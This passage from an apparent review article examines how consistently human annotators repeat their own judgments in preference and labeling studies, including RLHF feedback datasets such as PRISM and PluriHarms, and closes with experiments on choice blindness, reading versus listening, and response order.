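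Different people agreed far less often. The overall split of answers on the contested pairs implies that two people's answers would match only 50% to 60% of the time. So most people had a fairly steady view of who should get the kidney, but their views differed.

### Labels for short texts

Machine translation is the only area of language research where researchers report self-agreement somewhat regularly. More than half of the papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found in their search are about machine translation, and most of those concern human judgments of translation quality. Their own two-week labeling experiment covered four other tasks, with 50 texts in each. They chose texts on which the original annotators had disagreed, so typical texts would probably produce more agreement.

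The sixteen annotators labeled texts rather than comparing them. They decided whether a post was offensive, whether a text was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a word such as "it" referred to something.

| Task | Options | Two annotators agree | Same annotator agrees after two weeks | Self-agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
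| Offensive language | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% | 0.54 |
| Entailment (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% | 0.59 |
| Reference of a word | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% | 0.61 |
| All four | | 66.7% | 74.2% | |

The last column corrects self-agreement for chance using Bennett's S, which sets chance agreement at 50% for two options and 33% for three. Offensive language has the second-highest raw self-agreement but the lowest corrected score, because it has only two options and guessing therefore produces more matches.

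Overall, different annotators disagreed on 33.3% of labels, and the same annotator disagreed with their earlier self on 25.8%, which is a surprisingly small gap. If annotators all had the same tendencies and varied only from one occasion to the next, the two rates would be equal. An individual's own inconsistency is therefore large enough to account for about three-quarters of the disagreement between people. For the contested kidney pairs, it could account for less than half.

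Measuring only inter-annotator agreement doesn't distinguish these situations. Low agreement on a contested kidney pair mostly reflects differences in values, while low agreement on these text labels could come largely from people who would not repeat their own answers. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that inattention may explain some of the inconsistency, and that a larger experiment could give different results.

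### Comparisons of AI responses

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. For each question, a language model wrote one response using stored information about the person and another without it. The researchers selected pairs in which this information made a substantial difference. Participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

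Three days later, ten of these people repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 (68.0%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices (73.9%) where they had originally called one response much better, and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better.

The overall figure comes from only 75comparisons by ten people. If we treat the comparisons as independent, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 57% to 79%. But some people may be more consistent than others. If a tenth of the variation in whether a choice repeats comes from differences between people, the interval widens to about 54% to 82%.

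The figure for slight preferences could easily be luck, since someone who flipped a coin would match on at least 17 of 29 comparisons about 23% of the time. The interval for strong preferences runs from about 61% to 87%. The gap between strong and slight preferences is 15 percentage points, with an interval from −7 to 37, so these data alone don't establish that strong preferences are more repeatable.

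The tie option complicates the comparison with chance. A change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a mismatch even though the annotator did not reverse the choice, so the 32% of comparisons that failed to match is an upper limit on reversals. The tie option also means that someone answering at random would match less than half the time. In the main study, people called the responses about the same in 18% of judgments. A random annotator who chose ties that often would match on only 41% of repeats, which makes 17 matches out of 29 look less like luck.

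The setting also differs from ordinary RLHF annotation because these people judged answers to their own questions, whereas paid annotators usually judge answers to someone else's. They may have known better what they wanted, which would make them more consistent. But they also had to decide how much personal detail they liked in an answer, and that preference may vary from day to day. Each person had different questions, so the study has no figure for inter-annotator agreement on the same pairs to compare with the 68.0%.

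Because slight preferences had low consistency, the researchers evaluated their reward model only on pairs where people had expressed a strong preference. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of those choices, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% self-agreement. However, a good model can score higher than self-agreement, because its prediction has to match only one variable human answer, while self-agreement requires two variable answers to match each other.

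*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used a stricter design for its repeated similarity ratings. Eight people each saw three pairs of AI responses a second time, with the sides reversed and at least 12 other pairs in between. They rated overall similarity first and, a day later, meaning and form separately. They gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 19 of 24 for meaning and 18 of 24 for form, and no score changed by more than one point.

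Exact matches are harder on a five-point scale than on a two-way choice, so 16 of 24 shows more consistency here than it would in a comparison. However, reversing the sides is a weaker test for similarity ratings, because similarity doesn't depend on order and an annotator who tends to favor the left-hand response can't express that tendency. The same people gave the top score in 46 of 48 cases where the two responses were identical. They evidently recognized identical texts, which supports the earlier point that placebo pairs are hard to disguise in writing.

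### The studies side by side

| Study | Judgment | People | Repeated material | Interval | Order at the repeat | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spicer and colleagues, first experiment | Choice between lotteries | 155 | 47 pairs, 4 times | Same session | Other choices in the same or a different order | 80.7% |
| Spicer and colleagues, second experiment | Choice between lotteries | 28 | 72 pairs, 12 times | Up to a week | Other choices in the same or a different order | 76.0% |
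| Jenke and King | Two-way survey question | 53 surveys | 1 question, twice | Moments | Identical question | 77.0% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, larger study | Choice between patients | 52 | 3 contested pairs, up to 20 times | Up to two weeks | Sides switched at random | About 80% (converted from stability) |
| Boerstler and colleagues, larger study | Choice between patients | 52 | 3 easy pairs, up to 20 times | Up to two weeks | Sides switched at random | 98% to 99% (converted from stability) |
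| Abercrombie and colleagues | Category label | 16 | 200 contested texts, twice | Two weeks | Single texts, so no sides | 74.2% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Choice between AI responses | 10 | 75 pairs, twice | Three days | Identical pairs | 68.0% |
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | Rating of overall similarity | 8 | 24 repeats | At least 12 pairs later | Sides reversed | 66.7% (exact score) |

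Self-agreement depends heavily on which pairs the researchers chose to repeat, as the two rows for kidney patients show, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking. The 68.0% for AI responses is the lowest figure for a two-way choice, but its confidence interval includes the 76% and 77% found for lotteries and survey questions. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that people are less consistent when judging AI responses than when making other choices.

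### Close calls

The clearest pattern in these studies is that people change their answers most when the two options seem about equally good to them. In the first lottery experiment, people chose more consistently when the lotteries differed more in expected value (the average payout over many plays). In the second, a standard test found the same effect, but a Bayesian analysis favored no effect.

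Boerstler and colleagues examined this person by person. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's kidney choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave each feature, such as years of life gained. They then added up the weighted features to get that participant's priority score for each patient. On the contested pairs, participants whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). The method itself may have produced part of this correlation, because the repeated pairs supplied about a fifth of the answers used to estimate the weights.

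The amount of information to compare seems to have mattered less. One of the easy pairs differed in all five features, just like the three contested pairs, yet people's answers to it were 99% stable. Unlike with the contested pairs, nearly everyone agreed on which patient had the better claim.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this if the randomness is in the act of choosing, because a person's answers then match more often as the margin grows. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a difference between strong and slight preferences that fits this prediction, and the lottery and kidney results make that difference more believable than the 75 comparisons would alone.

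### Carelessness, wording and chance

An accidental click could also make an answer change. To check for this, Boerstler and colleagues, in their larger study, showed people which patient they were about to give the kidney to after each choice and let them go back. People went back in fewer than 2% of trials with repeated pairs, so accidental clicks can explain very little of the inconsistency.

On each contested pair, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, so haste doesn't explain the inconsistency. For one pair, unusual answers took an average of 13.7 seconds and usual ones took 9.1 seconds. People were apparently hesitating over a hard decision. However, the researchers recruited only people with excellent records on an online research platform and discarded sessions in which someone failed an attention check, so carelessness could matter more among ordinary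 annotators.

Badly worded questions are another possible cause. Jenke and King took four questions from a major US election survey and compared the original wording with a version that followed better survey practice. One revision, for example, split a question that had asked two things at once. Self-agreement rose slightly for two questions and fell slightly for the other two, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Placing the same leading question before both showings, which should have put people in a similar frame of mind each time, also had almost no effect.

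These results make sense if a biased question pushes both of a person's answers in the same direction, because correcting the bias then moves both answers back and leaves the match between them unchanged. Clearer annotation guidelines could similarly make comparisons more valid without making them more repeatable. Confusing guidelines might still reduce self-agreement if annotators interpret them differently each time. Jenke and King made answers less stable with a deliberately baffling question, but it was far more confusing than any they had seen in a real survey.

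One explanation is that some randomness is inherent in how people decide. Researchers who hold this view ran eight experiments. In one, they told people that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice and candidate B a one-in-four chance, and gave no other information. People then voted for four different offices. The best rule for being right was to choose A every time, but 45% of people did not follow it. Across all eight experiments, which varied the probabilities and the instructions, the average share who did not follow the best rule was 50.5%.

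Jenke and King relate this to probability matching, in which people choose each option about as often as they think it is the better one. Someone who is 75% sure that A is better would then choose A 75% of the time, and two of their answers would match 62.5% of the time. If everyone in the 53 surveys had the same probability of choosing their favored option, that probability would have to be about 87% to produce the 77% self-agreement.

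The voting experiments support this explanation only partly. Someone who picks A for three offices and B for the fourth may be hedging on purpose, not unknowingly answering the same question in two ways. The near-perfect consistency on easy kidney pairs shows that inherent randomness does not affect all choices equally. Jenke and King found that answers were more stable when the options were further apart, but the difference was too small to explain most of the instability in their surveys. Their surveys may have included few pairs as one-sided as the easy kidney pairs.

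### Models fitted to different sessions

Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether training a model on the same person's answers from a different day would change its predictions about new pairs, the kind a reward model has to make. They trained a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each session. In the larger study, they used every model to predict the choice for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients.

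Two models trained on different sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Some of the disagreement within a person arises because one session provides only about 60 answers. To measure that part, the researchers simulated people who always followed a fixed rule. Models trained on different sessions of the same simulated person agreed on 88.6% of pairs.

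The models disagreed on 11.4% of pairs even when they learned from perfectly consistent simulated answers, and on 20.4% when they learned from real ones. The nine-point difference suggests that people's inconsistency affected what the models learned, but it could also arise partly because the simulated rule, which used one feature at a time, was easier to learn than the way real people decide. These models were also far smaller than a reward model, and each learned from one person, whereas a reward model combines answers from many annotators.

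### Practice

People became more consistent as they gained experience with the lotteries. In the first experiment, the biggest improvement came after the first round of choices. Hey had earlier found that repetition reduced the noise for some people but not for others. Spicer and colleagues found strong evidence that people were no more consistent when a round repeated an earlier round's order than when it used a new one.

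However, more consistent choices were not better by the usual standard. In the first experiment, people chose the lottery with the higher expected value less often as the rounds went on, and increasingly chose the one less likely to pay the lowest amount. The decline in higher-expected-value choices appeared in 88% of individuals. In the second experiment, people increasingly avoided the lottery with the worst possible outcome. Spicer and colleagues suggest that people may have started relying on simple rules, perhaps to save effort.

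An annotator whose record becomes more consistent over weeks of comparing responses may have learned to judge them well or may have settled on a shortcut, such as picking the longer one. The lottery experiments show that practice can increase reliability without improving the choices, but they don't show which explanation is more likely with text.

### Longer intervals

Abercrombie and colleagues found two studies of timing, by Li and colleagues (2010) and by Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017). In both, consistency fell as the interval between judgments grew. The lottery experiments add evidence from two-way choices. People made each choice many times, so the researchers could compare rounds close together with rounds far apart.

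In both lottery experiments, after allowing for the effect of practice, people were less consistent when more rounds separated two showings of the same choice. In the first, each additional round lowered the odds of a match by about 16%, enough to reduce self-agreement from 82% to 79%. In the second, each additional round lowered the odds by about 4%, which over ten rounds would reduce self-agreement from 78% to about 71%.

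The decline could be due to fading memory or a gradual shift in how people choose. Spicer and colleagues favor the shift as a possible explanation but did not test it against fading memory.

Choices from rounds on different days matched as well as choices from rounds on the same day, after accounting for the number of rounds in between. For these choices, the number of intervening decisions seems to have mattered more than the passage of a few days. An annotator may judge hundreds of pairs before seeing the same pair again, so a study that reports only the number of days omits something that could affect the result.

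Long intervals also cause people to drop out, as happened in the labeling experiment, and those who return may be more consistent than those who don't. Only ten of the 87 people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* took part in the retest. Jenke and King avoid this problem by asking both questions in one survey, but their design can't measure change over weeks. In the 1948 survey they use for comparison, people reported their choice of candidate twice, a month apart. Without assuming anything about the people who dropped out, Jenke and King could say only that between 11% and 33% changed their answer.

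## Inconsistent answers found in released feedback datasets

Planned retests are expensive, and many participants don't come back. Researchers can also search existing datasets for cases where someone happened to judge the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this with two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, which contain ratings on a 100-point scale, not choices between two responses. They use the measurements in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, to support their argument that the answers developers train on often may not be preferences at all.

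### Two datasets without planned repeats

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening message, received answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, and from then on participants rated two answers at a time, both from that model. The study included no planned repeats, but a participant who opened two conversations with "Hello" may well have received the same reply in both and rated it twice.

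For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful 150 prompts would be if an AI assistant answered them helpfully. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a question about how to traffic children. Everyone rated each prompt once, so the dataset contains similar prompts but no repeated ones.

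Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find pairs of similar items. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

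They chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences in a person's scores. A substantial number of differences are therefore likely to exceed it. If the differences follow a bell curve centered on zero, about 32% of them will be more than one standard deviation from zero in either direction, whatever the size of the standard deviation.

### What the PRISM pairs contain

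An appendix shows that 135 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In most of the others, the annotator was scoring a different answer to the same prompt, which is a good reason to give a different score. Ghafouri and colleagues then also required the model to be the same, which left 44 cases with gaps of 15 to 90 points. In the most striking case, an annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

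These 44 cases don't provide a rate of inconsistency, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many of the 547 consistent pairs were also exact repeats. The rate would be 7% if all of them were and 100% if none were.

Some of the 44 may not involve a delay either. One person gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply, which welcomed their thanks and mentioned investing tips. A reply that specific is unlikely to recur word for word in a separate conversation. After the first turn, both answers on the screen came from the same model, so this person may have seen two identical copies side by side and used the slider to pick one. In the first turn, a score could also depend on the other models' answers, since a plain greeting might seem fine on its own but dull next to a warmer one.

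Ghafouri and colleagues also give a median personal inconsistency rate of 56.4%, which seems to contradict the pooled 19.9%. Their percentages imply that 388 people had at least one similar pair and that 285 of these had no large gap, so the median for this group is zero. Weighting therefore can't explain the difference, even though a pooled rate counts each person once for each of their pairs and a median counts each person only once.

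The 56.4% probably comes from different data. In a second pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, described in another appendix, 54.9% were inconsistent. That pool is 64 times as large, so its pairs must have been matched more loosely. People have more reason to score two items differently when the items are less alike, so the higher rate isn't evidence that people contradict themselves more than half the time.

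### What the PluriHarms pairs contain

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs made the same request in different words and that in the other four one prompt was worse. They counted a person's ratings as inconsistent if they differed by more than 30 points on an equivalent pair, or if the person scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher on one of the other pairs.

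| Topic | Difference between the two prompts | Average ratings | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | Wording only | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Security research | Wording only | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Wording only | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Gaining children's trust online | Under 12, or 14 to 16 | 85.9 and 79.5 | 3.0% |
| Student records | Grades, or wider personal details | 28.4 and 51.1 | 7.4% |
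| Cruelty to a cat | Less graphic, or more | 68.2 and 74.2 | 10.0% |
| Self-injury | With a stated wish to avoid the risks, or without | 63.1 and 68.4 | 11.2% |

Under these rules, 78 of the 673 observations (11.6%) were inconsistent, down from the original 240. Part of the drop comes from about 106 cases in which people rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. The simple 15-point rule had counted these cases as inconsistent.

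The "wording only" label is also debatable. One reactor prompt asks how to override boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for a plan to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. One person rated them 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the requests as identical, but people rated the first about 15 points higher on average. Raters may have reacted to frightening words, or they may have thought that someone who wants more power is less dangerous than someone who wants to ignore alarms.

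The way Li and colleagues built the dataset makes the second explanation more plausible. They had a language model rewrite each starting prompt at 11 levels of harm while keeping the topic the same, and they kept at most two versions of each. If the reactor prompts came from the same starting prompt, then one was meant to be more harmful than the other. People's average ratings tended to rise with the intended level of harm, with a rank correlation of 0.59.

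Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey in which 15 people rated two reworded pairs. The average ratings shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was statistically significant for one of them. Two participants (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an average shift that large would normally require more than two people to move that far. The survey is also too small to establish how common such wording effects are.

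### Four kinds of answer

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same policy questions months apart, many gave answers almost unrelated to their earlier ones. He called such answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues add that answers change dramatically when surveys include a "don't know" option.

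Later psychologists, including Paul Slovic, argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. They use whatever considerations come to mind, so their answer can change with the wording of the question or the day they are asked. Unlike someone with a non-attitude, a person with a constructed preference has reasons for the answer, but those reasons may not last.

Ghafouri and colleagues combine these ideas with two further categories and assign each of the 44 PRISM cases to one of the four:

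| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference | 25 | A reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the item or misunderstands the task | 4 | An answer that only repeats the question, rated 47 and 1 |
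| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person has a real view that hasn't become firm | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

Under the recommended treatment, developers would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask more carefully where preferences are constructed, and fix the task where it causes artifacts. They would treat only genuine preferences as a reliable training signal.

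However, consistent answers alone don't show that a preference is genuine, because an annotator can consistently judge by the wrong quality. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and comparisons between groups of annotators to detect this.

The counts in the table are based on the researchers' judgment of each item, not on annotators' reports. The researchers considered the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether several criteria could conflict, and whether a stable preference was plausible. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 subjective, value-laden or task-based cases. Ghafouri and colleagues present this as evidence that the categories capture something real. But they used the type of content to help choose the category, so a strong association was likely from the start.

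Ghafouri and colleagues' classification also doesn't follow the tests they propose. Those tests link non-attitudes to different answers on the same item at different times, and constructed preferences to different answers when the wording changes. All 44 cases involve identical wording, so the tests can't separate the 25 from the 14. They concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

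A low match between repeated answers doesn't prove that someone has no preference. People choosing who should get a kidney were least consistent on close calls, although most still favored one patient. The greeting example is more persuasive than most because it's hard to imagine a view of that reply that would justify scores of both 10 and 100. However, a reward model's mistakes matter least on items like a reply to "Hello".

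### Does inconsistency make harm ratings more lenient?

To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an "inconsistency ratio" for PluriHarms. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings}}$$

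A ratio well below 1 means a person rated prompts on the same theme more similarly than random prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stable preferences. People with below-median ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between the ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive.

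This could be an artifact of the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything as maximally harmful has little room to vary and might look consistent for that reason alone. The formula partly corrects for this, because that person's random sets would also vary little and the ratio would be about 1. But the problem remains when someone gives maximum ratings only on certain themes.

Suppose a theme contains ten prompts about child safety, ranging from innocent to alarming. One annotator rates all ten at 100 and gives varied scores on other topics, so the ratio for this theme is zero. Another rates the five worst prompts at 100 and the other five at 20, and splits prompts on other topics the same way. This annotator's ratio is about 1, the same as for random grouping, even if they would repeat every rating exactly. The first annotator looks more consistent because they ignore differences between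 the prompts. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts at different levels of harm, so this effect could produce at least some of the reported link between consistency and severity.

The ratio also seems to depend heavily on the prompts. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the random-effects variance, and differences between people for only about a tenth. Age, education, politics and other personal traits barely predicted the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers can't screen out inconsistency by recruiting different people. We would also expect these results if the ratio mainly measured how varied the prompts in each theme were.

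They then simulated panels of five annotators and labeled a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. The main text reports that filtering out annotators with high ratios flips the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix gives 17 flips when only low-ratio annotators took part and 11 when only high-ratio annotators did. Filtering seems to have flipped only the first 17 of these, or 11.3% of the 150 labels. The 18.6% figure probably comes from adding the two results, which gives 28 flips, or 18.7%.

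The simulation lacks a comparison in which the researchers remove half of the annotators at random. One would help because Li and colleagues aimed to draw 64% of the prompts from the middle three of the 11 harm levels, where small changes in the average can flip a label. The low-ratio group was also stricter, so some labels would flip even if both groups were equally reliable. A flipped label isn't necessarily a better one, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

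### Objections and replies

Careless annotators might explain the inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms excluded the eight people who failed attention checks, and that the rest clearly distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. Li and colleagues included three obviously harmful prompts and three obviously harmless ones, which received average ratings of 92 and 7. But each person saw only three attention checks, and someone who loses concentration on 10% of prompts would pass all three 73% of the time, if every lapse on a check causes a failure.

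The Goldman Sachs pair gives the reply better support. If carelessness caused most of the large gaps, they should be about as common on that easy pair as on the harder ones, but they occurred in 5% of cases there, compared with 24% on the reactor pair and 22% on the security pair. Carelessness probably explains some of the gaps, but uncertainty about the harder prompts seems to matter more. For PRISM, the reply relies on an association between content and category that the coding helped to create.

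Another objection is that random errors cancel out over a large dataset and developers could extend their statistical models to handle the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to richer models but argue that the errors are systematic, because they follow features such as wording. The 15-point average difference between the reactor prompts is systematic in this sense if the requests really are equivalent, but the errors in the "Hello" ratings have no obvious direction and could well average out across many annotators.

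RLHF also works well in practice, which suggests that the data may be good enough. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several ways RLHF could appear to work despite errors in the data. The errors may be harmless in ordinary use, models may learn the robust patterns despite them, or the human evaluations that show success may contain the same errors. They don't test these explanations, but they argue that their claim is modest because it requires only that some answers fail to reflect preferences, while standard practice assumes that every answer reflects one. The PRISM examples support their claim, but they don't show that the problem is common enough to affect a trained model.

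### From ratings to choices

A person's ratings may change while their choice stays the same, because a bad mood may lower both responses' scores equally. But Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider is more demanding than a simple ranking and adds noise to each person's scores. Psychologists have also found that people sometimes choose one option but rate the other higher, so even a stable rating may not match the choice.

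Suppose that the difference between an annotator's two ratings of the same response has a standard deviation of 15 points, and that errors on different responses are independent. If one response is really 20 points better than another, the ratings will put the pair in the wrong order about 9% of the time. If it is only 5 points better, they will do so about 37% of the time. The same instability in ratings can therefore produce very different flip rates, depending on how close the responses are in quality and whether their errors are correlated.

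## Changing the annotator's situation while the responses stay the same

Old datasets can show that an annotator's answers vary, but they seldom show why, because nobody controlled the conditions. An experiment can keep two AI responses fixed and change something else, such as the order in which people read them. If people's choices then change, the responses can't be the reason. As in the taste tests, most of these experiments don't measure whether annotators agree with themselves, because different people often judged under each condition.

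### Showing annotators the response they rejected

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed 87% of the swaps and confidently explained choices they had not made.

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, looked for it in RLHF annotation. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After each of ten of these choices, workers saw a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for a reason. In four of the ten cases, it was the response they had rejected.

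Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% passed without comment. One worker had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page instead displayed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

Confusion this complete was less common than the 91% suggests. Wu had language models sort the written reasons by the response they described. Only 42 of the 200 reasons (21%) described the swapped response, while 69 matched the response the worker had really chosen and 71 were too vague to match either. A worker who explains their real choice from memory, without rereading the page, has not mistaken one response for the other. Eleven workers objected to at least one swap, and nine others noticed the trick without objecting and described it in a questionnaire afterward.

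Wu's 95% confidence interval for the share of swaps that drew no objection, 86.2% to 94.2%, treats the 200 swaps as independent. But each worker saw four swaps, and all 18 objections came from eleven workers. Allowing for this clustering widens the interval to roughly 84% to 95%.

A more serious limit is that participants never compared the same responses a second time, so the experiment measures whether people notice a false record of their choice, not whether they would repeat it. An annotator who always picks the same response could still miss a swap, and one who picks at random could notice it. Ordinary annotation also involves no swap, because the platform stores the original click. Wu cites an experiment with faces in which the false choice influenced what people chose later, but leaves test-retest stability with AI responses to future work.

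The result does cast doubt on using a confirmation step to catch accidental clicks. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, people saw which patient they had picked and could go back, but they rarely did. If they read that confirmation as loosely as Wu's workers read theirs, they would have missed most of their accidental clicks. Their near-perfect consistency on the easy pairs is better evidence that such clicks were rare.

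Wu's workers chose the same response as the dataset's original annotators on 56.1% of pairs, not far above the 50% that guessing would produce. That figure is inter-annotator agreement, not self-agreement. (Wu also trained reward models on deliberately swapped labels, but that experiment did not use these workers' answers.)

### Reading and listening

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, changed the format of the responses. They took 100 prompts from the PRISM dataset, each with two responses, and used speech software to record the responses. One group read them and another listened to them. The 94 people who passed an attention check rated up to 20 pairs each on PRISM's 100-point slider, then named a winner or a tie. About nine people judged each response in each format.

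Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses and not from the annotators or from error. For a single annotator it was 0.31 in audio and 0.24 in text. Averaging over k annotators raises a single annotator's reliability R₁ to

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

With about nine annotators, reliability was 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the same formula, text would need about 13 annotators to reach 0.80, while many reward-model datasets have one annotator per comparison.

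These figures describe ratings by several people who each judged once, so they don't measure self-agreement either.

Broukhim and colleagues then took the response with the higher average rating as the winner for each prompt. Readers and listeners had the same winner on 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance. If both groups had the same preferences, and the gap between two responses' ratings were as reliable as the ratings themselves, the winners would have matched on about 78. The gaps are probably less reliable. In a separate analysis of the prompts where AI models rated the two responses most alike, a single person's ratings picked the whole group's winner only about half the time. Comparing one group of readers with another would show how much of the mismatch is noise.

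Part of the mismatch looks systematic. On the 40 prompts that people needed the earlier conversation to understand, the winner changed between formats 68% of the time, compared with 35% on the other prompts. Noise alone would push the rate toward 50% but not past it, although with only 40 prompts, chance could explain some of the excess.

Listeners also seem to have judged by different criteria. Longer responses earned higher ratings in both formats, but the effect was about 40% stronger among readers. When people explained their choices, readers mentioned "detail" more often, while listeners more often mentioned "user" and "help". Among people who named a winner, readers had rated the two responses 41.7 points apart on average, and listeners 27.9. A developer who turns rating gaps into choices would therefore need a different cut-off for each format.

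### Response order

Every participant in the audio and text experiment received the two responses one after the other, in a balanced order. People rated the second response about 2.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.7), and the effect did not differ significantly between audio and text. A bias of this size would mainly affect comparisons between responses that people would otherwise rate almost equally.

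In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators favored the second response over the first by 5.1 percentage points. Position may not be the cause, because stronger AI models may have written more of the second responses. For comparison, people in Hunt's chewing gum test favored the first gum by about 22 points.

Having people rate each response alone can help show whether a preference for the first response is a position effect. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that annotators chose the first response in 43% of comparisons and the second in 37%. When the same annotators rated the responses individually, they gave the top mark to 23% of the first responses and 16% of the second. The first responses were apparently better, so their lead in the comparisons may not be a position effect.

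### Rating and choosing

Dsouza and Kovatchev compared rating with choosing. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and used 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, with two annotators judging each pair. Each annotator rated responses one at a time on a five-point scale and, on another occasion, chose between the same responses in pairs, with "no preference" allowed. The researchers then worked out which response each person's ratings favored.

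| Answers compared | Same answer | One answer is a tie | Opposite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator, rating and choosing | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Two annotators, both choosing | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Two annotators, both rating | 54% | 32% | 14% |

Switching an annotator between rating responses and choosing between them reduced exact agreement about as much as switching annotators did. However, a single annotator's preference reversed between the two tasks less often than two annotators chose opposite responses. Two annotators agreed about as often when rating as when choosing, so Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for the common belief that comparisons produce better data.

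This is close to a retest, because the same person judged the same pair twice. But no annotator repeated the same task, so the 40% of answers that didn't match include ordinary inconsistency as well as any effect of the format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people did repeat the same task, 32% didn't match. Subtracting 32% from 40% would give a poor estimate of the format's effect, because that study was too small and its pairs were too different from these.

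The two tasks also seemed to make different pairs difficult. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a pair ambiguous if its two annotators disagreed strongly, and the sets of ambiguous pairs from the two tasks had an overlap score of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the task than on the pair. With two annotators per pair, though, strong disagreement is partly due to chance, so the overlap might have been low even if people had repeated the same task.

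The earlier *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) suggests that seeing the other response can change how annotators judge a response. Annotators scored both responses in a pair from 1 to 7 while looking at them together. On 58% of 500 comparisons, the resulting order was inconsistent with the order implied by scores given to each response on its own. The paper's explanation is that people attend to different qualities when they can compare responses.

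### Wording and display

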